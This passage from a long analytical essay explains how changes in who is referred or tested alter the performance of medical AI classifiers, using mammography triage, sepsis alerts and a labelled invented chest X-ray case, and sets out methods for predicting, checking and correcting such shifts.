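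Retraining can turn the missing diagnoses into a lasting fault. If developers label every cleared case as healthy, the 141 hidden cancers enter the new training data as negatives. They are a tiny share of some 85,000 cleared mammograms but one in six of all the cancers, and Mirai gave them all low scores. The next version would learn to classify similar cancers as healthy. Leaving out the cleared cases avoids the false labels but also removes all low-scoring cases from the training data. If someone later lowers the threshold, the classifier will receive cases with lower scores than any in its training data.

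Acting on a model's warnings can spoil the labels even when no diagnosis is missing. In *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated hospital models whose warnings lead doctors to prevent the predicted outcome. When a warning saves a patient who showed every sign of approaching death, the record links those signs with survival. In one simulation, warnings prevented only 5% of the deaths that a model had correctly predicted, yet retraining on the new records lowered its AUC from 0.82 to 0.74. Part of that drop may come from another assumption, that neglect harmed 1% of the patients who the model had correctly predicted would survive.

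Using one model can also make another less accurate. When using a model for kidney injury prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of the 404 deaths linked to kidney injury disappeared from the data for a second model, which predicted death. The second model's AUC fell only from 0.86 to 0.83, but its specificity fell from 63% to 54%. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* quotes the researchers' description of this as a "model-eat-model world".

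### The whole pathway against its parts

Upstream triage can lower the downstream classifier's own figures without making patients worse off. In the two-score example with a correlation of 0.6, suppose the pathway flags a case only if both scores are above 1. It then catches 56% of positives and flags 7% of negatives. If the downstream classifier received everyone and used a stricter threshold to flag the same 7% of negatives, it would catch only 52% of positives. With triage, the downstream classifier also processes only 19% of the cases, although its AUC on those cases drops from 0.86 to 0.76.

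The eye-screening models show the same effect more starkly. The large model's specificity falls from 92% to 50% on the forwarded photographs, but the pair's specificity is 92%, the same as the large model's alone. Accuracy over the four grades of severity is 80.5% for the pair and 80.8% for the large model alone, and the pair requires half as many photographs to be uploaded. The large model's specificity falls because the small model now screens out most of the negatives that the large model used to classify correctly, not because the large model has become worse, so a deployer who monitored only the large model might switch it off unnecessarily.

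In this version, the large model overrules 12 correct referrals. Doshi and Shah prefer a design in which it can grade forwarded cases but not dismiss them. This raises the two models' combined sensitivity from 95% to 99% and lowers their specificity from 92% to 84%.

Mastrianni and colleagues prove that, in general, a rule-out pathway, which flags a case only if both the upstream model and the later reader find it suspicious, works better when their judgments are more correlated among the sick and less correlated among the healthy. If the two tend to miss the same cancers, adding the model loses few that the reader would have caught. Requiring both to agree also removes most false alarms if the two raise them about different healthy people.

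Breast screening seems to come fairly close to this, and the retrospective results are good. *A deep learning algorithm for reducing false positives in screening mammography* (2022) found that a rule-out program would have raised the average radiologist's specificity at an American centre from 88.9% to 92.4% without a material loss of sensitivity. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* (2023) discusses another American study, in which clearing 19% of the mammograms changed sensitivity from 90.6% to 90.1% and specificity from 93.5% to 94.2%. Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies of several triage designs and found 11% fewer recalls and about the same number of cancers detected. Most of these studies reused radiologists' past decisions, so they assume that radiologists would read a shorter list of more suspicious mammograms just as they read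 the full one.

MASAI needed no such assumption, because radiologists worked with the program during the trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without, and a specificity of 98.5% in both groups. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. That difference could easily be chance, but the data rule out a rate more than 20% higher with AI support. Women were randomised, so selection cannot explain the gain in sensitivity. We don't know how much of the gain came from triage, because the program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the result is only weak evidence about programmes that clear some mammograms unread.

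For those programmes, the San Francisco study shows the opposite problem. At a threshold of 0.20, the radiologists' sensitivity on the mammograms they still read rises from 83% to 90%, which would look excellent in a monthly report on their work, but the sensitivity of the whole pathway is 67%. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a shorter list with more cancers on it might help radiologists find some they would otherwise have missed. If they found 30% of those cancers, a figure chosen only for illustration, a threshold of 0.05 would reduce reading by 36% and miss no additional cancers overall. A threshold of 0.20 would reduce reading by 75% and miss 121 more cancers than before.

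## Predicting the shift from knowledge of the workflow

Somebody usually decides on a new selection rule before any patient arrives under it. The British government announced free rapid tests for everyone before it handed them out, and the vendor of an upstream model knows when the next version is due. A hospital team that hears of such a decision in time can work out roughly how the classifier's cases will change. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, call this "preemptive" maintenance, as opposed to waiting for a monitoring program or a clinician to notice a fault. They do not set out a method for it, but the selection formula suggests one:

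1. List every step between falling ill and reaching the classifier, and the step at which someone later records the diagnosis.
2. For each step, note who decides, on what information, and whether the classifier receives that information or something correlated with it.
3. Mark the steps that the new policy changes, and draw a diagram of what affects what.
4. Estimate the old and new selection probabilities for each class and symptom group, and mark the groups that the old rule excluded.
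5. Predict sensitivity, specificity and the flag rate, with measured rates where they exist and ranges where they don't.
6. Write the prediction down before the policy starts, along with the results that would refute it.

Castro and colleagues recommend a similar exercise to people who train programs on medical images. The first step is to review the background of the dataset. The second is to determine whether the image causes the label or the reverse, by asking whether digitally editing the image before it was labelled could have changed the label. Editing could have changed the outline a doctor draws around a tumour, but not a laboratory result. The next steps are to identify differences between the datasets and in how staff take the images, and to establish whether selection depended on the image, the label or both. The last step is to draw the full causal diagram.

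Castro and colleagues compare training data with data from the place of use. A team facing a new policy compares two rules in the same place. Much of the background therefore stays the same, and the question of how cases are selected matters most. Asking only whether selection depends on the image, the label or both is too narrow, because a doctor who listens to a patient's chest before ordering an X-ray is selecting on something that is neither the image nor the diagnosis. Castro and colleagues mention selection on causes of the image or label, but not in their list of recommendations.

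### An invented case: X-rays at the front door

This case and its numbers are invented. An emergency department uses a classifier to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Its only input is the image. Until now, a doctor has examined each patient before deciding whether to order an X-ray. From 1 March, the triage nurses, who see patients first, will order one for most adults with chest symptoms so that the image is ready when the doctor arrives. In February, the team that maintains the classifier lists the steps in the workflow.

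| Step | Who decides | On what information | Does the classifier receive it? | Change in March |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coming to hospital | Patient, family or ambulance crew | How ill the patient seems | Indirectly, since sicker patients tend to have clearer signs on the image | None expected |
| Ordering the X-ray | Doctor until March, then nurse | Doctor: symptoms, oxygen level, chest sounds. Nurse: symptoms and oxygen level | Indirectly | Yes |
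| Taking the X-ray | Radiographer | Whether the patient can stand | Yes, because bedside images look different | More patients who can stand |
| Sending the image on | Hospital software | Adult patient, front view | Yes | None |
| Recording the diagnosis | Radiologist | The image and the doctor's notes | Only the image | Notes often missing |

The last row is easy to overlook. Castro and colleagues point out that a radiologist's report may draw on blood tests and other results as well as the image. From March, radiologists will often read an image before any doctor has written notes, so they may report a doubtful shadow differently, and the recorded class could change for the same patient.

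The third row raises a separate problem, because a policy change can coincide with a change in measurement. Butler and colleagues describe a fictional sepsis model that fails at a second hospital because the monitors there measure vital signs differently. Giving some patients more weight hardly helps, because the measurements need recalibrating. If the emergency department buys another X-ray machine for the front door, the selection rule and the kind of image will change at the same time. It would be worth asking for the machine to arrive in a different month from the new rule, so that the team can measure each effect separately.

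### Drawing the diagram

Butler and colleagues explain their diagrams with the lung screening example, in which a health service widens its criteria from people aged 55–74 who have ever smoked. The central part looks like this:

$$\text{smoking} \to \text{lung cancer} \to \text{weight loss} \leftarrow \text{screening policy}$$

An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. The policy has an arrow to weight loss because patients diagnosed earlier have lost less weight, so weight loss is an unsafe input. Leaving out an arrow from the policy to lung cancer assumes that a person with a given smoking history is as likely as before to have the disease. Under that assumption, smoking remains a safe input.

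The diagram is too simple for a deployer, because the policy has only that one arrow. Wider criteria also bring in people who have never smoked and people of other ages, so the mix of smoking histories among those screened will change too. Showing this requires a node for whether a person reaches the classifier, which Castro and colleagues include in their diagrams of selection. For the X-rays, the important chain is

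$$\text{ordering policy} \to \text{X-ray ordered} \leftarrow \text{chest sounds} \leftarrow \text{extent of disease} \to \text{image}.$$

The team can now check the two standard assumptions, label shift and covariate shift. Among patients with pneumonia, those with more extensive disease tend to have worse chest sounds and clearer shadows on the X-ray. If chest sounds stop affecting who gets an X-ray, the images of pneumonia patients will change, so label shift fails. Covariate shift would require chest sounds to add no information about whether a patient has pneumonia once the image is known. Doctors can sometimes hear a pneumonia that the image barely shows, so covariate shift probably fails too.

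The diagram gives neither the size of the change nor its direction. For those the team needs numbers.

### Old and new selection probabilities

About 2,000 adults a month come in with chest symptoms, and 200 of them have pneumonia. The team groups the 2,000 patients by what the triage nurse already records and estimates how many in each group get an X-ray.

| Group | With pneumonia | X-rayed before | X-rayed after | Without pneumonia | X-rayed before | X-rayed after |
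|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 110 | 100% | 100% | 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Fever and cough, normal oxygen | 70 | 80% | 100% | 600 | 40% | 100% |
| Cough alone | 20 | 0% | 50% | 1,000 | 0% | 50% |

In the middle group, doctors used chest sounds to decide whom to X-ray, and they X-rayed 80% of the patients with pneumonia and 40% of the others. The nurses' checklist ignores chest sounds, so both figures will rise to 100%. The department's old guideline excluded patients whose only symptom was a cough. Nurses will send these patients for an X-ray if they have coughed for more than a week, which the team assumes is true of half of them.

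The number of X-rays therefore rises from 606 a month to 1,490. The new policy adds 24 patients with pneumonia and 860 without it, so prevalence among those X-rayed falls from 27% to 13%.

The team knows from past diagnoses that the classifier flags 90% of pneumonia patients with low oxygen and 75% of those in the middle group. Among X-rayed patients without pneumonia, it flags 30% of those with low oxygen and 15% of those in the middle group. Under the old rule, these rates give a sensitivity of 85%, a false-positive rate of 22% and a flag rate of 39%.

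Nobody has measured these rates for the newcomers. The old data contain no patients with a cough alone. The old rates are easier to misapply to the middle group, because the records do contain patients with a fever and a cough, but only those whose chests had worried a doctor. The 360 newcomers without pneumonia had reassuring chests and probably have clearer images, so the old 15% is likely too high for them. The team asks the radiologists for a range and settles on 40–75% for newcomers with pneumonia and 3–15% for those without it.

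Combining these ranges with the known rates gives the predictions for March:

| | February | March, predicted |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 606 | about 1,490 |
| Sensitivity | 85% | 79–84% |
| Specificity | 78% | 83–91% |
| Flag rate | 39% | 18–26% |
| False alarms | 96 | 122–225 |

*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection*, a 2026 review, warns that datasets with a high share of obvious disease can inflate a program's reported accuracy, which agrees with the predicted direction for sensitivity. Specificity improves, but so many more healthy people have an X-ray that the number of false alarms rises, and radiologists may well complain that the program has got worse.

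A deployer who assumed label shift and somehow knew that prevalence would fall to 13% would expect a flag rate of 30%, which is outside the team's range. A deployer who instead put a flag rate of 18–26% into the confusion-matrix formula, with the old error rates, would get a prevalence between −6% and 6%. The negative values are impossible, and most of the positive ones are low enough to suggest that pneumonia had nearly disappeared.

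### A prediction that data can refute

The team files this note before the policy starts:

> 20 February. From 1 March, triage nurses will order chest X-rays. In March the pneumonia classifier will receive 1,300–1,700 images, up from about 600 now, and will flag 18–26% of them, down from 39%. It will still flag about 51% of patients with low oxygen. Sensitivity will fall to 79–84% and specificity will rise to 83–91%. An overall flag rate below 16% or above 28% would refute this prediction. A flag rate outside 46–57% among patients with low oxygen would mean that something other than the ordering policy has changed.

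The limits of 16% and 28% allow about two percentage points for chance, which is reasonable for 1,490 images. Label shift predicts a flag rate of 30%, so observing that rate would suggest that the new patients look more like the earlier patients than the radiologists thought.

Patients with low oxygen serve as a control. They all get an X-ray under both the old rule and the new one, so the policy cannot change the mix of cases in that group. If the classifier suddenly flags 40% of them, the end of the winter pneumonia season or a fault in a machine is a more likely explanation than the policy change.

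The number of images shows whether the team misjudged how closely nurses would follow the checklist. British GPs often disregarded the guidance on calprotectin, and nurses may do the same with a checklist. If only 900 images arrive, the team was wrong about the nurses and should recalculate with the actual numbers before it judges its assumptions about the classifier. The team can check the counts and flag rates within the first few weeks, but sensitivity and specificity take longer because they require confirmed diagnoses.

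### A checklist for clinicians

Few hospitals have time to do all this for every change, so a list of prompts helps. The *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, provides one, grouped into changes in technology, changes in population and setting, and changes in behaviour.

The questions about population and setting cover changes in patient demographics, clinic type and disease prevalence, as well as new treatments, seasonal effects and new diseases. Some of the reported drops in performance are large. A program that predicts rheumatoid arthritis outcomes had an AUC of 0.91 at the university hospital that supplied its data and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital. The accuracy of a cataract program fell from over 98% in a pilot study to under 89% in a trial across several hospitals.

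Under behaviour, the checklist covers financial incentives, patients' habits, clinical practice, changes in the names and definitions of diseases, and the effect of the AI program on its own users. Its example for patients' habits is the surge of self-referrals after news about Angelina Jolie. For clinical practice, it cites a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result did. Finlayson and colleagues warn that if staff start to order such tests routinely, patients' risk scores may rise artificially. The emergency department would have this problem if its classifier also received X-ray orders as an input, because from March an order will no longer be a reliable sign that a doctor was worried.

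The checklist has no questions about referral criteria, screening eligibility, the threshold for hospital admission, rounds of screening or patients who have stopped coming. Its questions about what lies "upstream" of the model cover devices and record systems, but not another model that decides which cases reach it. A careful reader could put the nurses' new policy under clinical practice, but she would have to think of it herself, because the examples there are bundles of laboratory tests and pen marks on skin.

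Two more questions would cover most of these gaps. The first is who can now reach the model but could not before, and who no longer can. The second is whether any person or program that passes cases to the model has changed its criteria. The team should answer both separately for people with and without the disease. The checklist's usual remedy is to retrain or redesign the model, which for the X-ray classifier would have to wait until the hospital had diagnosed enough of the newcomers.

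### Whether policy changes show up in data

Predicting shift from the workflow is worth the effort only if policies make a measurable difference often enough. Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023), in *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, looked for changes in the records of a health insurer whose members live mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. They trained models to predict whether each of 242 outcomes, such as a first diagnosis of diabetes or an abnormal blood test, would appear in a patient's claims in the next three months. For each year from 2015 to 2020, they tested the previous year's model and a new one on that year's data. If the new model was clearly better, they concluded that a shift had occurred.

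A shift appeared in 98 of 1,010 comparisons (9.7%). Of these, 62 were in 2020, when American guidelines called for hospitals to postpone non-urgent care and visits for routine services fell. The other 36 were before 2020, and 32 of those concerned laboratory results. Some arose because many laboratories, around the start of 2018, began to calculate kidney function with a different formula and recorded it under a different name. A model could therefore correctly predict poor kidney function and still be counted as wrong. Combining the names into one outcome solved the problem.

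Colonoscopy shows that a model's own performance record can be misleading. The share of patients who had a colonoscopy within three months fell from 1.2% to 0.8% in 2020. The 2019 model's AUC rose that year, which would have reassured anyone monitoring it, but a model trained on 2020 data did much better.

Ji and colleagues also report that 93.0% of the comparisons showed a shift in at least some group of patients. Their algorithm searched for groups in which the old model did worse, and they confirmed the shifts on separate data. But the algorithm could use the outcome to define a group, so a hospital could not pick out such a group until it knew the outcomes. Most of the examples concern what doctors did or recorded rather than which patients reached a classifier. The study gives a hypothetical example of a changed selection rule, in which cancer screening starts at 45 instead of 50 and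 the old model misses cancers in the newly screened patients.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from a widely used sepsis model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The health systems included the University of Michigan.

| | Three weeks before the first case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 |
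| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Wong and colleagues write that cancelled operations and sicker remaining patients can explain the higher share. If none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have left 953 alerts among 6,634 patients, or 14%. The loss of healthier patients therefore accounts for at most 5 of the 11 percentage points, and the rest must come from patients who were sicker or had a new disease.

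Cancelling operations could not have raised the total number of alerts either, yet the total went up by 43%. A hospital that had based its prediction only on cancelled operations would have found within three weeks that it was wrong. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so it does not show how the error rates changed.

### Who hears of a change first

In the invented case, the head of emergency nursing would know about the new policy months ahead, because she has to write the checklist and train the nurses. The X-ray department would know soon afterwards, since it needs more staff. The person who maintains the classifier might find out from a graph in April, and the company that sold the classifier might never find out.

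According to Davis and colleagues, the maintenance of clinical models has long relied by default on user complaints. The University of Michigan learned of its problem when nurses complained of too many alerts, and it paused the alerts between three and four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission. Complaints also depend on people recognising an error. ECRI, an American patient safety non-profit, surveyed 124 people, mostly responsible for quality, safety or compliance. Of these, 31% said they had seen an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading in the previous year, and 35% were not sure whether they had. A slow fall in sensitivity would be even harder to notice, because a missed pneumonia produces no alert to complain about.

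Finlayson and colleagues propose a governance committee that asks medical leaders and departments to report major changes in practice, with a separate reporting route for frontline staff. Davis and colleagues add that someone has to work out which models each planned change could affect, and they admit that this takes a lot of expert time.

Much of that work could start from the form that hospitals probably already use to approve new clinical protocols. It needs one extra question about whether the protocol changes who gets a test, a scan or a referral. If the answer is yes, the hospital would send a copy to the model's owner, who would keep a register of which tests feed which classifier and what the selection rule was when someone last measured the error rates. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, already asks people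 who publish health datasets to describe known or *expected* changes in population and medical practice, and the register could follow the same format. For an upstream model, the hospital would need a contract clause requiring the vendor to announce new versions and thresholds.

The notice helps little if nobody can act on it. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI's head, Marcus Schabacker, urged buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who has the power to take a device offline.

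### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many diagnostic classifiers as medical devices, but its firmest rules concern changes to the device rather than changes in the patients it is used on. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a manufacturer who changes a device with premarket approval generally has to file a supplement, unless the change follows a plan the agency has already authorised. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises manufacturers to use these plans for foreseeable model updates. A hospital that lets nurses order X-rays has not changed the device. The duty to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused could apply later, but only after a patient had been harmed and someone had connected the harm with the classifier.

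The FDA's advice on monitoring performance, in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is weaker because it is a draft and not binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal year 2027. The FDA has also asked for public comment on how to monitor devices in use and what should trigger a further assessment, according to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*.

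On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in practice. In the Taiwanese news article *FDA 授權 AI 醫材突破 1,600 款 攜手 ECRI 建立醫院監控系統追蹤實測成效*, 康 (2026) reports that participating hospitals will supply 12 months of data, and quotes Schabacker's warning that a device that did well in tests may behave quite differently with other patients and workflows. If the hospitals recorded their selection rules with the results, the project could show how often predictions like the one for the X-ray classifier come true.

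*Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* notes that the European Union's Medical Device Regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for surveillance after a device goes on sale. The manufacturer is the party least likely to hear about a new triage checklist. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is more relevant because its rules for high-risk systems place duties on the organisations that use them. Those rules, which have yet to take effect, require such an organisation to monitor the system and, as far as it controls the input data, to ensure that they are sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. A hospital that decides who gets an X-ray arguably does control those data. But these requirements do not mention notifying anyone when a referral rule changes.

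### Incomplete knowledge against ambiguous statistics

One objection is that predictions like the one for March rest on guesswork. The team guessed how many coughing patients the nurses would send, and the radiologists guessed how often the classifier would flag them. Another team might have chosen different groups. Davis and colleagues think some shifts, perhaps most, are subtle or are side effects of decisions made for other reasons, so nobody will announce them. Butler and colleagues concede that causal diagrams are often wrong or incomplete, and that professional norms and how a hospital allocates resources may be hard to describe formally.

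Automatic monitoring avoids much of this and can work well. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* simulated shifts using 186,266 eye photographs and concluded that effective tools exist for detecting the shifts that matter clinically. A good detector would very probably react to the emergency department's new images within days.

A fall in the flag rate from 39% to 22% could mean that healthier people are having X-rays, that pneumonia has become less common or that a machine is faulty, and the rate alone cannot identify which. Each cause calls for a different response, and Butler and colleagues note more generally that different causes can produce the same statistical pattern. Davis and colleagues add that a monitor may trigger an update over a change that is statistically significant but clinically unimportant. Tracking error rates directly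 would resolve more of this uncertainty, but *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* points out that this requires people to keep labelling new cases, and Ji and colleagues note that outcomes may not be known until some time after the prediction.

The guesswork is also less of a weakness because the team has written down numerical estimates that can be checked. If the radiologists are badly wrong about the newcomers, the team will probably see it in the flag rate within a month. The team can reduce the subjectivity further by asking the head of nursing and the classifier's maintainer to fill in the table of selection probabilities separately. Where their figures differ widely, counting patients at the front door for a day would be more useful than further discussion.

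Monitoring provides no information about groups that the old rule excluded until those patients arrive. Analyzing February's images could not reveal that about 500 people a month with only a cough will soon be added. Someone who has read the nurses' checklist knows this in advance and can arrange to collect confirmed diagnoses for that group from the first day.

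## Checking the prediction and adjusting the classifier

Suppose that in March the emergency department takes 1,450 chest X-rays, and the classifier flags 24% of them overall and 52% of those from patients with low oxygen. All three figures fall within the ranges the team wrote down in February, so its account of the new ordering policy has passed a first test. But many combinations of sensitivity, false-positive rate and prevalence would produce a flag rate of 24%. The team still has to find out how the classifier performs on the patients added by the new policy and whether to change anything.

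### Would this patient have qualified before?

The easiest further check requires two extra fields in the record, one for how the patient came to the classifier and one for whether she would have qualified under the old rule. If a policy only widens access, the patients who would have qualified before are still in the data, and within each class they should look as they did before. If a policy narrows access, the comparison is between the patients who still qualify and patients in the old data who would have met the new rule.

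Existing records sometimes contain enough information to tell newly eligible cases from those that qualified under the old policy. *Evaluating lung cancer screening disparities in an integrated healthcare system* counted 28,046 people eligible for lung screening under the 2013 American criteria and 60,676 under the wider 2021 criteria. The share aged 60 or under rose from 32% to 47%, but if the larger group contains the smaller one, about 13,000 of the 32,600 newcomers were over 60 and presumably qualified through the lower smoking requirement. A deployer therefore needs both age and smoking history to separate the two groups.

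In the emergency department, the old rule depended on what the doctor heard through a stethoscope, which the triage nurse doesn't record. The doctor still examines each patient, but later. The team could add a tick-box for doctors to record, before they open the image, whether they would have ordered an X-ray. If the prediction is right, doctors will tick "yes" for about 300 patients a month among those with a fever, a cough and normal oxygen, and the classifier will flag about 26% of them, as it did in February.

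Asking people why they came for a test is more reliable than inferring their reasons from the written criteria. *Reasons for getting a COVID-19 test* (2020) reports a British government survey of 23,677 people at 25 test sites in early September 2020, when the rules mostly required symptoms. Only 48% gave symptoms as their main reason for coming, and 27% gave a reason that the government counted as outside the rules, most often contact with someone who had symptoms. The percentages are rough because respondents chose whether to answer, but a deployer who assumed that everyone at those sites had symptoms would still have been badly wrong.

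### Telling a new policy from a new disease

If cases that would have qualified under the old policy have also changed, the policy is not the whole explanation. For example, one British COVID-19 survey kept testing randomly sampled households while the public testing rules changed. *Omicron-Associated Changes in Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) Symptoms* reports that, among infected people in the survey who had symptoms, loss of taste fell from 44% in mid-October 2021 to 16% at the start of January 2022, after the Omicron variant had become dominant. Loss of smell fell from 45% to 13%. A change in testing policy cannot explain this, since the survey did not choose people by their symptoms. *Variant-specific symptoms of COVID-19 in a study of 1,542,510 adults in England*, based on separate random samples, also links Omicron to less frequent loss of smell and taste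 and to more cold-like symptoms.

A classifier that relied on loss of smell would have missed more infections that winter, even among people who had always qualified for a test. Three months later, England stopped free testing for most people. A comparison of autumn 2021 with summer 2022 would have shown one large change in the infected class, caused by both the change in symptoms and the change in testing policy.

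The uninfected class can also change by itself. *Symptoms and Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 (SARS-CoV-2) Positivity*, which used the same household survey, found that sore throats became more common from April 2021 among both infected and uninfected people, likely because of other seasonal infections. England offered rapid tests to everyone in the same month, so a test centre might easily have attributed its entire increase in sore throats to the new rule.

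Deployers also need to rule out changes in how data are recorded. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, examined 12 years of records from a Boston hospital. The data fell into two clusters, before and after American hospitals adopted a new version of the international diagnosis codes. Models that predicted death in hospital did worse when trained on one period and tested on the other. A deployer can often date such a change exactly, and it should affect patients from every referral route, whereas a new referral rule should mainly affect patients from some routes.

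Even with good records, comparing patients who meet the old criteria before and after the change can mislead, because some of the later patients may not have sought testing under the old policy. If publicity for open testing brings in people with mild coughs who used to stay at home, the group that meets the old criteria will contain more mild cases even though the disease has not changed. Patients who would have come in under either policy, such as those with low oxygen in the emergency department, make a safer comparison.

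### When people learn what to report

The check also fails if people claim a symptom to qualify for a test. Suppose that under the old symptom rule, 400 healthy people in the town of 10,000 said they had a cough because they wanted a test. The 1,600 uninfected people with real symptoms produce 640 false positives, and these 400 produce about 20. The developers would have measured a false-positive rate of 33% instead of 40%. Once testing opens to everybody, nobody needs to pretend, and the rate among people who report symptoms rises to 40%. The team would see a change in the group that should have stayed the same, and would look for a new virus or a software fault. A stricter rule would lower the measured rate in this group, since it gives people a reason to start pretending.

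How often this happens is hard to establish. In *The prevalence of feigning and concealment of Covid-19 infections*, 14% of an international sample admitted pretending to have COVID-19 at least once, and cough and fever were among the symptoms they claimed most often. Most did so to stay at home or get out of something rather than to get a test, so the figure shows little more than that people know which symptoms to name.

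Clinicians can also game ordering software by entering whatever a rule requires. Tajmir, Raja and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of Clinical Decision Support on Radiography for Acute Ankle Injuries*, randomised staff at an urgent care centre to work with or without software that asked for the signs in a well-known rule before they could order an ankle X-ray. To check for gaming, an investigator compared 158 of the software's entries with the clinicians' own notes. The notes conflicted with 1.3% of entries and agreed with 10.7%, and the rest were too incomplete to check. That makes about two conflicts among 19 checkable cases, which is far too few to show whether staff were gaming the software. A conflict also need not mean that the clinician was dishonest. *Justification* cites a 4.2% error rate in similar orders for scans of the lung arteries, and suggests causes such as mistakes in the record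 and complicated symptoms.

Where possible, a deployer should therefore use a measurement, such as temperature or oxygen level, to decide whether a case meets the old eligibility rule. The measurement method also has to stay the same. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which patients report their own temperature at one site and clinicians take it at another, so "fever" means something different at each site.

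### Estimates within symptom groups

If the record includes the symptoms that decide selection, the deployer can do more than compare groups. Write $z$ for those symptoms. If everyone with the same $z$ has the same selection probability $s(z)$, the selection formula applied within one class and one symptom group gives

$$p(x|y,z,\text{selected}) = p(x|y,z)\,\frac{s(z)}{s(z)} = p(x|y,z).$$

The old error rates therefore still hold within each symptom group, but not for all cases combined. This is true even if the disease becomes more common, as long as it still looks the same within each group. The deployer can apply the confusion-matrix estimate to each group using that group's rates, then average the results, weighted by group size.

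For the test centre that admits everyone with symptoms and one in ten people without them, the old overall rates gave a prevalence of 23%, when the true prevalence was 38%.

| | People tested | Flag rate | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Estimated prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With symptoms | 2,900 | 62.4% | 90% | 40% | 45% |
| Without symptoms | 710 | 7.5% | 30% | 5% | 10% |

The weighted average is 38%, which is correct. The estimate for people without symptoms has a large standard error, about four percentage points, because the classifier's two rates are close together in that group. This has little effect on the total, since these people are only a fifth of those tested. The larger difficulty is that a centre that had never tested anyone without symptoms would first have to measure the 30% and 5%.

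The symptom record also has to be as detailed as the criteria staff used to select people. If staff recorded only whether people had a cough but admitted those with the worst coughs first, people with the same record had different chances of selection, and the formula no longer applies.

Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove the same result for demographic groups in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*. They warn that if a hospital has set a classifier to flag two groups equally often and prevalence then rises in only one of them, the flag rates will no longer be equal, except in special cases, even though the classifier's error rates within each group have not changed.

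*A generalized approach to label shift* goes on from prevalence to the individual patient. Under its assumption that $p(x|y,z)$ stays fixed, the corrected odds for a two-class problem are

$$\text{new odds given } x,z = \text{old odds given } x,z \times \frac{\text{new odds of disease given } z}{\text{old odds of disease given } z}.$$

If only the mix of symptoms among the visitors has changed, the last fraction is 1, and a classifier that receives both $x$ and $z$ needs no correction. This is a good reason to give the classifier the symptoms that decide admission. It needs the correction when the disease has also become more or less common in some groups.

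The new probability of disease in each group is unknown, so the method, called the conditional probability shift model, estimates it by iteration. It starts with the old probabilities, calculates each new case's chance of disease, fits a logistic regression of those chances on $z$, and uses the result to recalculate the chances. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates converge.

The experiments used records of 33,166 intensive-care patients, with age (above or below 60) as $z$. The researchers sampled the data so that a disease was equally common in both age groups at first and then became much more common in the older group. The scores here are the average of sensitivity and specificity for chronic lung disease, which started at a prevalence of 5%.

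| New prevalence in older patients | No correction | Best label-shift method | Conditional probability shift model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 55% | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 75% | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The advantage is large only when the shift is extreme. When prevalence started at 20%, a rival method called SEES, which makes a similar assumption, sometimes did slightly better. More importantly, the experiments drew patients by age and diagnosis, which guarantees that $p(x|y,z)$ stays the same, so they test the method only when its assumption is true. The paper leaves to future work the question of how well the method tolerates small violations, which are the main worry in a real clinic.

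### Reweighting the old cases

Deployers who know the old and new selection probabilities can also predict the new error rates from old diagnosed cases. They weight each old case by its new selection probability divided by its old one. Suppose the centre goes from testing one in ten people without symptoms to testing half of them, and still tests everyone with symptoms. Old cases with symptoms get a weight of 1, and those without symptoms get a weight of 5.

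| Old records | Number | Flagged | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, with symptoms | 1,300 | 1,170 | 1 | 1,300 | 1,170 |
| Infected, without symptoms | 70 | 21 | 5 | 350 | 105 |
| Uninfected, with symptoms | 1,600 | 640 | 1 | 1,600 | 640 |
| Uninfected, without symptoms | 640 | 32 | 5 | 3,200 | 160 |

Sensitivity should fall from 87% to 77% (1,275 of 1,650) and the false-positive rate from 30% to 17% (800 of 4,800). The deployer can calculate both new rates before the new rule starts.

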